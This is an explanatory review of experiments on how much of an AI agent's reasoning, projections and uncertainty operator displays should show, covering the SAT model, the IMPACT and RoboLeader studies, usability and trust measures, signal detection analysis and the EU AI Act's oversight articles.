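# Transparency and usability in operator interfaces that show how an AI system works

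## What operators are shown, and how transparency and usability are measured

Many AI systems work under the supervision of a person, whom human-factors researchers call the operator. The operator directs the system, monitors it or acts on its advice, using an interface that shows some of what the system is doing. These researchers use "agent" to mean software or a robot that plans, recommends or acts with some independence. To find out how much of an agent's workings the interface should show, experimenters have built several versions of one screen and compared how people perform with each.

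One such screen belongs to IMPACT, a planning prototype from US military laboratories. A single operator manages unmanned ground, air and sea vehicles that protect a coastal base. The agent draws up two plans, recommends plan A, and offers plan B as a slightly worse alternative. In the simulation, the operator has two minutes for each planning problem. During that time, the operator receives alerts about intelligence, weather, sea state or road conditions that the agent does not receive. *Visualization Techniques for Transparent Human‒Agent Interface Designs* (Cha, Barnes and Chen, 2019) reports that these alerts made B the better plan in three-eighths of the trials.

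At a minimum, the screen has to show the two plans and the vehicles in each. The designer can add the agent's reasons (for example, it weighted speed above fuel), its forecast (how long each vehicle will take to arrive) and its uncertainty (it has no information on the road near the east gate and has assumed it is clear). Any of these might help the operator see that, after an alert, plan A is no longer justified. But the operator has only two minutes, and each addition takes time to read.

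### Showing, understanding and trusting

Transparency is how far an interface lets the operator see what a system is doing, why, and what it expects to happen. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014), a US Army Research Laboratory report, defines it as a "descriptive quality of an interface", namely its ability to help the operator understand an agent's intent, performance, future plans and reasoning. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, instead defines transparency as the operator's awareness of the agent's behaviour, reliability and intention.

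Under the first definition, a designer sets transparency by choosing what the screen shows, whereas under the second, it can be known only by testing the people who use the screen. The first is more useful for reading experiments because it separates what the designer varied from what the operator took in. Operators may take in little of what a screen shows. Chen and colleagues discuss an icon called DICON that packed five kinds of evidence about trust and risk into one set of coloured panels. They thought users would probably have trouble with it because there were too many combinations of colour and position to remember, and some differed by only one small change. Similarly, participants made little use of the maps that took up part of the first IMPACT display.

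Usability is how effectively, efficiently and satisfactorily people can do their task with an interface. Perceived usability is only the operator's own rating of it. An operator may well prefer a clean screen on which they make worse decisions, so ratings cannot replace measurements of performance.

Trust is calibrated when it matches trustworthiness, so that people rely on a system as much as it deserves. Chen and colleagues take the term from Lee and See (2004). Calibrated trust is high for an agent that is always right, moderate for one that is somewhat unreliable and low for one that often fails. Too much trust leads to misuse, in which the operator follows bad advice or fails to notice a fault because no alarm went off. Too little leads to disuse, in which the operator rejects good advice, often after a run of false alarms.

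Greater transparency should therefore sometimes reduce trust. Chen and colleagues say that if a display reveals that an agent is unreliable, a person who understands the display ought to trust the agent less. However, *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), a later review of the same research programme, cites evidence that showing uncertainty can increase trust in a less reliable agent, because people learn that the agent flags the cases in which it may be wrong. So one can't judge whether a higher trust score is good or bad without knowing how reliable the agent was.

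### The three levels of the SAT model

Many of the military experiments are based on the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model, which Chen and colleagues proposed in 2014. It sorts what an interface can show about an agent into three levels.

Level 1 is the agent's current state, its goals and the actions it proposes. For example, FLEX-IT, a prototype control interface for unmanned vehicles, draws a possible route as a dashed line on a map and makes the line solid once the operator confirms the plan.

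Level 2 is the agent's reasoning, including the constraints it considered. Chen and colleagues describe designs by Kilgore and Voshell, who suggested drawing each vehicle's icon larger the sooner it could reach the target, and more opaque the better its equipment suited the task. If the agent passes over the nearest vehicle because its equipment is poorly suited to the task, the operator can see the reason from that vehicle's large but faint icon.

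Level 3 covers the agent's projections, which include the outcome it predicts, the likelihood of success and the uncertainty of both. The second version of the IMPACT display showed these on four vertical scales, for time, coverage, fuel endurance and general capability. Each plan's circle was higher on a scale the better the agent expected the plan to do, and a hollow circle meant the projection was uncertain. The graphic also showed level 2 information, because it ordered the scales from left to right by the weight the agent gave them.

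The SAT model's three levels come from Endsley's 1995 account of situation awareness, which is what a person knows about a changing environment. Endsley distinguished perceiving the elements of a situation, comprehending what they mean together, and projecting what will happen next. A driver perceives brake lights, comprehends that the traffic is stopping, and projects that the gap ahead will close. In the SAT model, the interface supports perception at level 1 by showing what the agent is doing, comprehension at level 2 by showing why, and projection at level 3 by showing the expected result. The model also draws on descriptions of software agents in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions, and on Lee's proposal that interfaces should display an automated system's purpose, process and performance. Lee wanted this display simplified so that the additional information would not overload the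 operator.

The levels of transparency in the SAT model need not build on one another, unlike Endsley's levels, where nobody can comprehend what they have not perceived. Chen and colleagues note that an operator short of time may need only the proposed action and its projected outcome (levels 1 and 3), without the reasoning (level 2). The experiments that followed mostly did not test this. Both IMPACT experiments, and the first two on a small robot that accompanies an infantry squad, added the levels cumulatively (level 1, then 1+2, then 1+2+3), so none of the four tested levels 1 and 3 without level 2. Several of them added uncertainty last, as a separate step written "+U".

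The levels of the SAT model also overlap. Chen and colleagues list an agent's past performance under both level 2 and level 3, so "level 2" may cover different information in different studies. Lyons's 2013 models, which Bhaskara summarises, offer an alternative to the SAT model. They cover similar ground in describing what a robot should convey about its purpose, task, analysis and surroundings. They also have the robot show what it has registered about the human, including who is responsible for which task and whether the operator seems tired or distressed. Most of the experiments concern only the first kind of information.

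### Why a designer cannot simply hide the workings

In the IMPACT task, operators need to know why the agent chose plan A to judge whether an alert affects it, even if the explanation takes time to read. An alert about high wind matters if the agent chose the plan for its fast aircraft, but hardly matters if the agent chose it for sensor coverage from the ground. Operators who see only the recommendation cannot tell which reason applies. They can accept every plan and be right five times in eight, or override some plans on a guess.

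*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* gives a general example. An agent plans around constraints x, y and z, but the operator has an intelligence report showing that z no longer matters. If the interface lists the constraints, the operator can tell the agent to drop z. Otherwise, the operator may never realise that the plan could be better. Operators often contribute knowledge that the agent lacks, and that knowledge is hard to apply when they can see the agent's conclusion but not its premises.

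Hiding how a system works can also lead operators to trust it too little or too much. Chen and colleagues cite earlier studies in which operators doubted an agent's actions because they could not follow its state or rationale. Automation bias, a tendency to accept a machine's advice without adequate checking, appeared in earlier work with RoboLeader, an agent that mediates between an operator and a team of robots, when the experimenters gave the agent a high degree of autonomy. Transparency also matters for responsibility, because US military doctrine, as Cha and colleagues describe it, makes human operators answerable for what these systems do and assumes that they understand the risks and limitations involved.

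None of this shows that the most detailed display is best. Chen and colleagues expected workload to rise with the amount of information because operators would have more to read, but thought that good graphics and ready-made calculations could offset part of the increase. Early experiments did not clearly support these expectations. In the studies that Bhaskara reviewed three years later, added transparency did not seem to change workload or response time, although in some of them the highest level of detail made decisions worse.

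### What the EU AI Act asks for

Hiding how some AI systems work will also be unlawful in the European Union. The AI Act places special duties on high-risk systems. Examples on the European Commission's *AI Act* page include safety components in transport and other critical infrastructure, software that scores exams or sorts job applications, credit scoring, and AI in robot-assisted surgery.

Article 13, in the European Commission's consolidated text, sets separate requirements for the system and the instructions that come with it. The system's operation must be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output" and use it appropriately. A deployer is the organisation or person that puts the system to use. The instructions must include "concise, complete, correct and clear information". This requirement to be both concise and complete applies to the instructions,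 not to the live screen. The instructions must cover the intended purpose, the tested level of accuracy, foreseeable circumstances that create risks, the performance for particular groups of people where appropriate, the hardware the system needs and the arrangements for human oversight.

Article 14 of the European Commission's text covers the live screen. Providers, the companies that put systems on the market, must design high-risk systems with "appropriate human-machine interface tools" so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its capacities and limitations, spot anomalies, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, stop the system safely, and remain aware of automation bias, which the article explicitly names. These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate".

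Neither article specifies how much detail to provide or how to test whether the operator has understood it. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis of the provision on awareness, argues that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. The argument has some force, because a warning label might well make an operator aware of automation bias while the screen layout continued to encourage it.

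The duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but in July of that year the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI", postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were late. Articles 13 and 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that fall under the safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices and lifts. These dates do not depend on when the standards appear, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

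### Measuring what a display does to its operator

Experimenters usually take several measurements at once, because a display can improve one and worsen another.

The System Usability Scale measures perceived usability. After using an interface, people rate their agreement with ten statements from 1 to 5. Five statements are favourable (e.g. the system was easy to use) and five are unfavourable (e.g. it was needlessly complex). A favourable statement contributes its rating minus 1, and an unfavourable one contributes 5 minus its rating. The experimenter multiplies the sum of the contributions by 2.5 to get a score from 0 to 100. The score is not a percentage, and it does not identify which part of the screen people liked or disliked. It also depends on what they noticed, so someone who accepted a bad plan without realising it has no reason to rate the interface lower.

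The NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, measures workload, the mental effort that a task demands. After the task, people rate six things: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration. In the original procedure, each person also compares the six in pairs to show which mattered most, and these comparisons determine the weights for the average. Many researchers skip that step and take the plain average. If a study finds no difference in workload when an interface shows more detail, the detail may have been easy to absorb, or people may have ignored it.

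Experimenters can test whether people took in the detail by stopping the simulation, blanking the screen and asking questions. The established version of this method is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). The questions follow Endsley's levels: where is the robot heading, why did it change course, and will its battery last to the next stop? The experimenter compares the answers with the true state of the simulation. Of these measures, this tests understanding most directly, but the pauses interrupt the task, and the questions favour what people remember over what they could have looked up. Early studies rarely used it, and only one of the five in Bhaskara's review measured situation awareness.

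Response time is usually the interval between the agent's recommendation and the operator's decision. It is easy to record but hard to interpret on its own, because an operator who decides slowly may be confused or checking carefully, and one who decides quickly may understand the recommendation or be indifferent to it. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* describes a 2014 experiment in which Helldin and colleagues showed people how accurate and how uncertain the sensors behind an automated target classifier were. With this information, people classified more targets correctly and trusted the system more, but they also took longer and reported more workload. Whether the display was an improvement depends on how much time the job allows.

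The remaining measures concern operators' decisions. Chen and colleagues sort these decisions using signal detection theory, which separates a person's ability to tell two things apart from their general readiness to say yes.

| Agent's advice | Operator's response | Outcome | Signal detection term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Accepts | Proper use | Hit |
| Right | Overrides | Disuse | Miss |
| Wrong | Accepts | Misuse | False alarm |
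| Wrong | Overrides and corrects | Correct rejection | Correct rejection |

Their own version has a fifth row, for an operator who rightly distrusts the advice but then makes the wrong correction. That case cannot occur when there are only two plans, because rejecting A means choosing B.

Many experiments report proper use and correct rejection as separate rates, and readers need both. If a new display raises proper use from 80% to 90%, it may have helped people recognise good advice, or it may have made the agent sound more convincing, so that people agreed with it more often whether it was right or wrong. An operator who accepts nine plans in ten without looking at them would also score 90% on proper use.

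Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d prime", puts the two rates together:

d′ = z(rate of accepting right advice) − z(rate of accepting wrong advice)

The function z converts a rate into a position on the standard normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. The indiscriminate operator accepts right and wrong advice at the same rate, so the two terms cancel and d′ is 0. d′ increases as people get better at telling right advice from wrong.

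The figures below are invented, for an agent that is right in five trials out of eight, as in IMPACT.

| Display | Accepts right advice | Accepts wrong advice | d′ | Correct decisions overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan only | 80% | 40% | 1.1 | 72.5% |
| Plan with persuasive text | 90% | 57% | 1.1 | 72.4% |
| Plan with informative reasons | 90% | 40% | 1.5 | 78.8% |

Both of the fuller displays raise proper use by ten points, but only the informative reasons help people tell good plans from bad ones. With the persuasive text, correct rejection falls from 60% to 43%, sensitivity doesn't change, and operators make no more correct decisions than they do with the plan only. The persuasive text makes them readier to accept any advice, right or wrong. The criterion, c = −½ × [z(rate of accepting right advice) + z(rate of accepting wrong advice)], measures this readiness and becomes more negative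 as it grows. It moves from about −0.3 with the plan only to about −0.7 with the persuasive text.

The formula assumes that right and wrong advice produce normally distributed impressions of equal spread in the operator, an assumption made more for convenience than because it is known to be true. It also has no finite value when a rate is exactly 0% or 100%, so experimenters then have to make a small adjustment. Such rates are common where wrong advice is rare. If an operator sees eight plans and three are wrong, the rate of accepting wrong advice can only be 0, 33, 67 or 100%. The problem gets worse with more reliable agents, because an agent that errs once in fifty trials gives each operator almost no chance to show whether the display helps them catch an error.

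## Supervising unmanned vehicles: the fullest display gave the most correct decisions

The two IMPACT experiments tested whether operators catch more of an agent's mistakes when they can see more of how it works. College students acted as operators and commanded two vehicles in the air, two on the ground and two on the water. *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) describes the first experiment, in which every student completed eight missions with each of three displays. In three of each eight missions, plan B was the better choice because of information that the operator had and the agent lacked.

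Bhaskara describes how the operator had to pick that information out of four messages that arrived before each mission, including patrol reports and vehicle updates. Only two of the messages mattered for the coming decision. None of the displays could flag the error, because the agent had no information about it.

### What each level put on the screen

The sparsest display showed the vehicles on a map and a bare statement of the plan, such as "A1 sector search on friendly boat". The second display added the agent's reasoning. A text box listed the factors behind the recommendation, including speed, coverage, the vehicles' capabilities and the environment. Beside it, a graphic resembling a pie chart showed each factor as a wedge whose size and colour varied by factor.

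The third display marked what the agent was unsure about. The affected wedge and vehicle icon became see-through, and a line of text gave the reason, such as the unknown effect of fog on speed. Accounts of this display differ slightly. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*, the Army team's own review, lists projections, including uncertainty, while Bhaskara mentions only uncertainty. If the display contained both projections and uncertainty, the experiment cannot show which helped.

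### More correct decisions at no measured cost

Operators accepted 76% of the agent's correct recommendations when the display showed only the basic plan, 87% when it also showed the agent's reasoning, and 89% when it added uncertainty. The increase from 87% to 89% was too small to count as a reliable difference. Operators rejected 55% of incorrect recommendations with the basic plan, 67% with reasoning, and 81% with uncertainty added, and both increases were statistically significant. The basic-plan figures are calculated from the reported increases.

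These rates give an estimate of sensitivity (d′), which measures how well operators told right advice from wrong. With the basic plan, operators accepted 76% of right recommendations and 45% of wrong ones, so d′ is z(0.76) − z(0.45) = 0.71 + 0.13, or about 0.8. The same calculation gives about 1.6 (1.13 + 0.44) for the display with reasoning and about 2.1 (1.23 + 0.88) for the fullest display.

| Display | Accepts right advice | Rejects wrong advice | d′ | Criterion c | Correct decisions overall |
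|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic plan | 76% | 55% | 0.8 | −0.3 | 68% |
| Reasoning added | 87% | 67% | 1.6 | −0.3 | 80% |
| Uncertainty added | 89% | 81% | 2.1 | −0.2 | 86% |

Operators with the basic display did only about six points better than if they had accepted plan A every time, so they had little to judge the recommendation by. Adding the agent's reasoning roughly doubled their sensitivity and barely changed their general readiness to agree (the criterion). Adding uncertainty raised sensitivity again and, if anything, made them slightly less ready to agree. In this experiment, then, the extra detail helped operators judge the recommendations and did not simply make the agent more persuasive.

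The last three columns are only illustrative because they are calculated as if the whole group were one person. A proper analysis calculates d′ for each operator and averages the results. Each operator also saw only three wrong recommendations per display.

Mercado and colleagues found no increase in workload with greater transparency, either in operators' own ratings or on an objective measure, and operators took no longer to decide. Earlier research had led the researchers to expect both drawbacks. Operators also rated both fuller displays as more usable than the basic one, with no difference between the two fuller displays.

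Operators also trusted the agent's suggestions more with the fullest display than with the basic plan. Yet they accepted fewer of its wrong plans, so their reliance on it became more accurate. Their trust in how the agent analysed information stayed the same across the three displays. Mercado and colleagues had predicted this, because the information on the screen was always accurate even when the recommendation was not.

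It is less obvious why a note about uncertainty should help with errors caused by missing intelligence. Bhaskara interprets the note as encouraging operators to question the agent. It may also have shown them where to look. An operator who reads that fog's effect on speed is unknown has a reason to search the messages for information about visibility.

### A second experiment separates out uncertainty

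For *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance* (2020), Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues tested 53 students on a revised version of the screen. Most of the transparency information now appeared in its own area below the map, as text and the four scales for time, coverage, fuel and capability.

According to Bhaskara, even the least detailed of the three displays included reasoning. It showed how heavily the agent weighted each of the four factors and gave a sentence or two on each plan, such as which aircraft was fastest and which ground vehicle could avoid pedestrians. The second display added projections, showing each plan's position on the scales and forecasting in words which vehicle would arrive first. The third added a two-part statement of what information the agent lacked and what it had assumed instead. In one example, the agent lacked information about how long a search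 would take and assumed "that the man will be found quickly".

The Army team's review describes the same three steps as Bhaskara's account, but the summary of Stowers and colleagues' 2020 article lists basic information, then reasoning, then reasoning with uncertainty. The summary's arrangement would make the experiment nearly a repeat of the first one. Only the arrangement that the review and Bhaskara describe can separate the effect of uncertainty from the effect of projections.

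Operators again gave the most correct answers with the fullest display, without a significant rise in workload. This time they took a few seconds longer to respond, which Stowers and colleagues attributed to the additional reading. That delay is small when the operator has two minutes.

It is less clear than the overall ranking suggests how much showing uncertainty improved decisions. The team reported significant gains in proper use and correct rejection for the fullest display over the one with reasoning only, but the fullest display added both projections and uncertainty. The team reported no significant advantage for the fullest display over the one just below it, which already had projections. The experiment therefore supports showing projections and uncertainty together, but leaves open whether showing uncertainty would help on its own.

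### Better decisions with a display that people rated lower

In the same project, Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency*, reported that operators performed better and relied more on key parts of the interface once the display showed uncertainty, but that usability "appeared to decrease". Operators rated the display with projections highest on the System Usability Scale. They rated the display that also showed uncertainty lowest, although they made the most correct decisions with it.

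The evidence that usability ratings fell from the second display to the third is weaker than it looks. Bhaskara points out that the 2016 paper did not include full statistics for the result. The team later described the overall effect of display level on usability as significant, which means that operators did not rate all three displays alike, but this does not show that the fall from the second to the third was reliable. In the first experiment, adding uncertainty information to the display had not lowered the ratings.

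If the fall in usability scores was real, it could have come from the screen or from the agent. The uncertainty statements gave operators more to read, and the designers showed uncertainty in both graphics and words without testing the two separately, so one clumsy element may have lowered the score. But the items on the System Usability Scale refer to "this system", which could include the agent, and Stowers and colleagues themselves wrote of the perceived usability of the agent. A student might give the system a lower rating because its agent often reports uncertainty, even if the screen is well laid out.

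Results on trust fit the second explanation. *Effects of Agent Transparency on Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (Chen, Barnes and colleagues, 2017) reports two studies of displays based on the SAT model, in which operators' trust increased with transparency up to a point but did not rise further when uncertainty was added. People may think less of an agent that often reports uncertainty, yet still use that information well when they decide. A designer who went by the ratings would have removed the uncertainty information and kept the second display. Judging by the team's performance figures, that would have been a mistake, or at best would have saved only a few seconds.

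### An Australian task in which the agent's errors were visible

A group centred on the University of Western Australia has since run a series of experiments on a similar but faster task. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) had 131 undergraduates each complete 100 missions with a low-transparency display and 100 with a high-transparency one. Each participant saw 25 wrong recommendations per display, compared with three in IMPACT, which allowed a much more precise estimate of how often each person caught an error.

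In each mission, participants had up to 25 seconds to choose the better of two vehicles, based on travel time, how easily others could discover the vehicle, and fuel consumption. The percentage weights of these three capabilities varied between missions. With weights of 80, 10 and 10, participants needed to compare only the first capability, but with 45, 45 and 10 they had to balance two. Symbols on the map stood for conditions, such as rain, that improved or worsened one capability by a stated amount. Only the symbols on a vehicle's path counted.

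An automated adviser called the Recommender did this calculation and was right 75% of the time. When it was wrong, it had left out a relevant condition, miscalculated its effect, or both. The low-transparency display showed only how the Recommender ranked the capabilities by importance. The high-transparency display also showed which vehicle it rated better on each capability, with bar graphs of its scores and its adjustment for each condition.

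Participants could therefore find the error on the screen. If the rain symbol lay across a vehicle's path on the map but did not appear above that vehicle's bar, the Recommender had missed the rain. The experimenters also put harmless errors into a tenth of the missions in which the recommendation was correct, to stop people from rejecting advice as soon as they saw any error.

| Measure | Low transparency | High transparency |
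|---|---|---|
| Accepts right advice | 86% | 91% |
| Rejects wrong advice | 72% | 73% |
| d′ | 1.81 | 2.15 |
| Criterion c | −0.25 | −0.39 |
| Time for a correct decision | 11.7 s | 10.7 s |
| Workload (1 to 10) | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| Trust (1 to 5) | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| System Usability Scale (0 to 100) | 57.6 | 61.1 |

Every difference in the table is statistically significant except the one in rejecting wrong advice. The fullest display gave participants more to look at, yet they decided faster, felt less burdened and preferred it, probably because its bar graphs spared them mental arithmetic. The gains are modest (one second of decision time, a third of a point of workload, three and a half points of usability), but here perceived usability and measured performance improved together.

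The table also lets us check the shortcut used above for the first IMPACT experiment, which was to calculate d′ from the group's average rates. Here the shortcut gives about 1.7 and 2.0, while the averages of the participants' individual scores were 1.81 and 2.15. The shortcut's values are slightly low but put the displays in the right order, so the IMPACT estimates are probably usable as a ranking, though not as exact values.

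The overall accuracy results are less impressive. Since the Recommender was right in three missions out of four, the acceptance and rejection rates imply correct decisions in about 82% of missions with low transparency and 86% with high. In earlier practice missions without advice, the same participants chose correctly about 83% of the time, taking around 14 seconds each. Participants had the least experience in those missions, so any bias in the comparison should favor the Recommender. Even so, advice with little explanation seems to have made people faster but no more accurate.

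### Why operators caught more errors in one task than in the other

In the first IMPACT experiment, correct rejection rose by 26 points from the sparsest display to the fullest. In the Australian experiment it rose by one point, even though the screen showed the evidence of each error.

Part of the explanation is probably that participants using the Australian low-transparency display could still work out the right vehicle unaided, because it included the map, the weights, the raw scores and a list of the conditions. An IMPACT operator with only the basic plan had no comparable way to reconstruct the agent's reasons. Time may also have mattered, since 25 seconds is little time to compare three graphs with a map when the recommendation already looks plausible. Tatasciore and colleagues suggest that people do not always process transparency information closely enough to check the advice. An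 operator can quickly read a well-drawn graph of the Recommender's calculations as confirmation, but finding the missing rain symbol takes longer.

Whether this is acceptable depends on how serious each kind of mistake is. With the high-transparency display, people rejected good advice less often. If rejecting a good plan wastes fuel and accepting a bad one loses a vehicle, the display reduced the less serious kind of mistake.

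### A confidence label shifted agreement but not accuracy

Tatasciore and colleagues also gave about half of the participants a short confidence label with each recommendation. The labels described the Recommender as either "highly" confident, which the researchers had told participants meant 90% sure, or "somewhat" confident, which meant 60%. The advice was actually right at those rates.

The confidence labels affected how readily participants agreed with a recommendation. They accepted 91% of right advice and rejected 64% of wrong advice when the label was "highly confident", compared with 87% and 74% when it was "somewhat confident". The labels did not help them tell which recommendations were wrong, because d′, a measure of how well they distinguished right advice from wrong, was about the same at both levels of confidence. Overall, participants who saw the labels did no better than those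 who did not, with either display.

This seems at odds with IMPACT, where the displays that included uncertainty produced the best decisions, but Tatasciore and colleagues distinguish the two kinds of information. The IMPACT agent identified which input was uncertain, such as the effect of fog on speed, and the operator still had to decide whether that affected the plan. A confidence label rates the final recommendation and gives the operator nothing specific to check. The researchers had hoped that a low rating would prompt participants to use the bar graphs to look for the error, but the label had much the same effect with or without the graphs.

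Such a label can still help when low confidence usually means a wrong answer. Tatasciore and colleagues cite a 2006 experiment by McGuirl and Sarter on pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft. Pilots who saw the system's changing confidence were less prone to automation bias than pilots who knew only its overall reliability. Low-confidence advice was right only 25% of the time, so a pilot could do well by rejecting all of it, and some reported doing so. If low-confidence advice is right 60% of the time, rejecting all of it discards more good advice than bad.

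### Experiments in which detail made people agree more

Tatasciore and colleagues had found the same pattern as the 2024 result in a 2023 experiment, where fuller displays also made operators more inclined to agree with advice in general. Participants were better at telling right advice from wrong with high transparency, mostly because they accepted more of the right advice. Decision times, workload, trust and usability ratings did not change.

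Tatasciore and Loft, in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, studied the task under time pressure. Greater transparency again improved sensitivity and increased the bias towards agreeing. Participants rated the fuller display higher for trust and usability, and their workload did not change. Because the shift towards agreement recurred, the 2024 result is unlikely to have been an accident of one sample.

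Gegoff and colleagues (2023), in *Transparent automated advice to mitigate the impact of variation in automation reliability*, varied how often the automated adviser was right and told participants beforehand how reliable it would be. When reliability was lower, transparency helped participants reject correct advice less often and catch more of the wrong advice. When reliability was high, participants still tended to accept the occasional wrong recommendation, even with transparency. Tatasciore and colleagues summarise the explanation Gegoff and colleagues gave, which is that participants may not have looked closely at an adviser they expected to be right. If so, a transparent display is least likely to help with the rare errors of a very reliable system, which are also the errors operators are least prepared for.

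The clearest negative result comes from *Effect of automation transparency in the management of multiple unmanned vehicles* (Bhaskara, Duong and colleagues, 2021). According to Tatasciore and colleagues, greater transparency in that experiment increased automation bias, made people less likely to reject wrong advice, and left them worse at telling right advice from wrong. In the 2023 and 2024 experiments, by contrast, participants became readier to agree but still discriminated better, so the fuller display helped overall. In the 2021 experiment, the features that make a fuller display appealing, such as neat reasons and ready-made comparisons, apparently made bad advice look as sound as good advice.

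Participants may also check the advice less when the display shows more. In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (2023), participants could verify the advice with a calculator for a small financial penalty, and more money was at stake in some decisions than in others. When the stakes were higher, participants checked more often and rejected more of the wrong advice, but reported higher workload. Greater transparency reduced checking and removed the extra time participants otherwise spent on risky decisions, but did not make their decisions more accurate.

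The experimenters counted the reduced checking as a benefit, which is reasonable within their task because participants saved time and money without losing accuracy. The benefit is less certain outside the laboratory, because a display of the agent's reasoning can contain the same mistake as the recommendation it explains, whereas a calculator lets the operator test the recommendation independently.

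## Convoys, a squad robot and mission planning: experiments in which more detail had a cost

IMPACT operators rejected the most wrong plans when the display showed the most information. In a simulated convoy task, however, operators caught far more of the agent's mistakes when it gave a reason for its advice, but most of that benefit disappeared in a group that also saw how old its information was. *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) describes two experiments on this task for the US Army Research Laboratory, each with 60 participants whose average age was about 21.

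The operator travelled in one vehicle and supervised two unmanned ones, one on the ground and one in the air. When the convoy approached a possible hazard marked on the map, the agent RoboLeader suggested another route, which the operator accepted or rejected. Messages from a commander made clear whether the hazard was real or had cleared. If it had cleared, the correct choice was to keep to the original route. Each operator completed three half-hour missions and received 18 suggestions, 12 of them right and six wrong.

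At the same time, operators had to watch camera feeds for hostile people, answer the commander's questions and ignore messages meant for other units. A new message arrived about every 30 seconds. Operators had 15 seconds to acknowledge each suggestion, but the simulation then paused until they decided, with no time limit.

### A reason helped, but adding its age removed most of the benefit

In the first experiment, Wright and colleagues randomly assigned 20 people to each of three versions of RoboLeader's messages. The first version recommended a change of route without explanation. The second added the reason, such as a possible roadside bomb. The third gave the reason and when RoboLeader had received the report behind it, such as one, four or six hours ago. All three groups had enough information from the map and the commander to choose correctly without RoboLeader.

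| Measure (group average) | Suggestion only | Reason added | Reason and time added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong suggestions accepted (of 6) | 3.25 | 1.14 | 2.65 |
| Right suggestions rejected (of 12) | 0.85 | 1.10 | 0.75 |
| Correct decisions (of 18) | 14.1 | 15.7 | 14.7 |
| Perceived usability (8 to 56) | 46.8 | 40.8 | 45.8 |
| Trust (12 to 84) | 58.6 | 54.4 | 61.6 |

Giving the reason cut wrong acceptances by about two-thirds (p = .001, r = .55). Researchers usually call an effect size r of .3 medium and .5 large. The group with the fullest display, which added the time, accepted significantly more wrong suggestions than the group who saw the reason alone (p = .016, r = .43). Its average was closer to that of the group with no explanation, although Wright and colleagues did not test those two groups against each other.

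Operators with the fullest display did not do significantly worse on correct decisions overall. Even the gain from adding the reason fell just short of statistical significance on that measure (p = .053, r = .25), because all three groups accepted nearly all of the right suggestions, which made up two-thirds of the total.

Individual results also varied widely around the averages. Eight of the 60 participants accepted all six wrong suggestions, and six of those eight had received no explanation. Twelve participants made no mistakes in their 18 decisions, and half of them were in the group who saw the time, so the extra number did not confuse everyone.

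### Why the age of a report might lead people to accept bad advice

Wright and colleagues added the time to encourage operators to judge the quality of RoboLeader's information. They told participants what the number meant but not how to use it. A four-hour-old report of a bomb might mean the danger had probably passed, or only that nobody had checked since. Wright and colleagues think this ambiguity led operators to defer to the agent. Wright's 2016 dissertation on the same experiments, *Transparency in human-agent teaming and its effect on complacent behavior*, describes the agent's reasoning in this version as "so transparent as to become ambiguous".

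The 2017 report also suggests that the fullest display overwhelmed people, but its measurements give this little support. That display added one short item to the reason. Operators who saw it took 8.1 seconds per decision on average, against 7.5 seconds for those who saw the reason alone, a difference that was not significant. Their overall workload rating was slightly lower (60.7 against 65.2 out of 100), and they tended to report less time pressure. They also scored higher on questions about the people and objects around the convoy (r = .31). Wright and colleagues suspect that this group watched the convoy's surroundings at the expense of the route decisions. That would explain these results without any overload from reading, but the experiment did not test it.

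The instructions may also have affected the results. Wright and colleagues told participants that the alternative route was at least as safe as the original, and the map showed no hazards on it. An operator who was unsure how to interpret a four-hour-old report could therefore accept the detour without apparent risk. If rejecting the suggestion had looked safer, the same ambiguity might have led people to reject more suggestions, including correct ones.

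The time of a report gave the convoy operator another fact to interpret, with no rule for weighing it against the commander's message, whereas the uncertainty notes in IMPACT pointed to something specific to check. A designer could supply such a rule, for instance by marking a report as out of date once the commander had sent newer information about the same place. Wright and colleagues did not test a display like this, so their result concerns report times shown without explanation and may not apply to report times in general.

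### The most useful display got the lowest ratings

Operators caught the most errors with the version that gave only the reason, but they rated it the least usable. Its usability ratings were significantly lower than those for the version with no explanation (r = .37) and the version with both the reason and the time (r = .31). Operators also trusted it significantly less than the version with the reason and the time (r = .28), although the overall effect of the display on trust was not significant.

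Wright and colleagues interpret the low ratings as a sign that these operators were more critical of RoboLeader. This is plausible, since the operators could see more clearly when its reasons no longer held, and it was wrong a third of the time. Their lower trust may therefore have been better calibrated. The drop in the usability score is harder to explain. The questionnaire asked about the RoboLeader display and system together, so irritation with the agent's mistakes could have lowered the score for the display.

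As in the second IMPACT experiment, a designer who relied on ratings would have chosen the wrong display. Based on the convoy ratings, the designer would even have chosen to give no explanation, and this led people to accept more than half of the bad suggestions.

### With more on the map, operators rejected more good advice

The second experiment used 60 new participants, again 20 per group. The map now showed possible hazards on both the original route and the alternative. RoboLeader's explanations were also longer, listing every hazard and the weight the agent gave it, for example a possible bomb (high), a possible sniper (medium) and dense fog (low). The third version added the time of each report.

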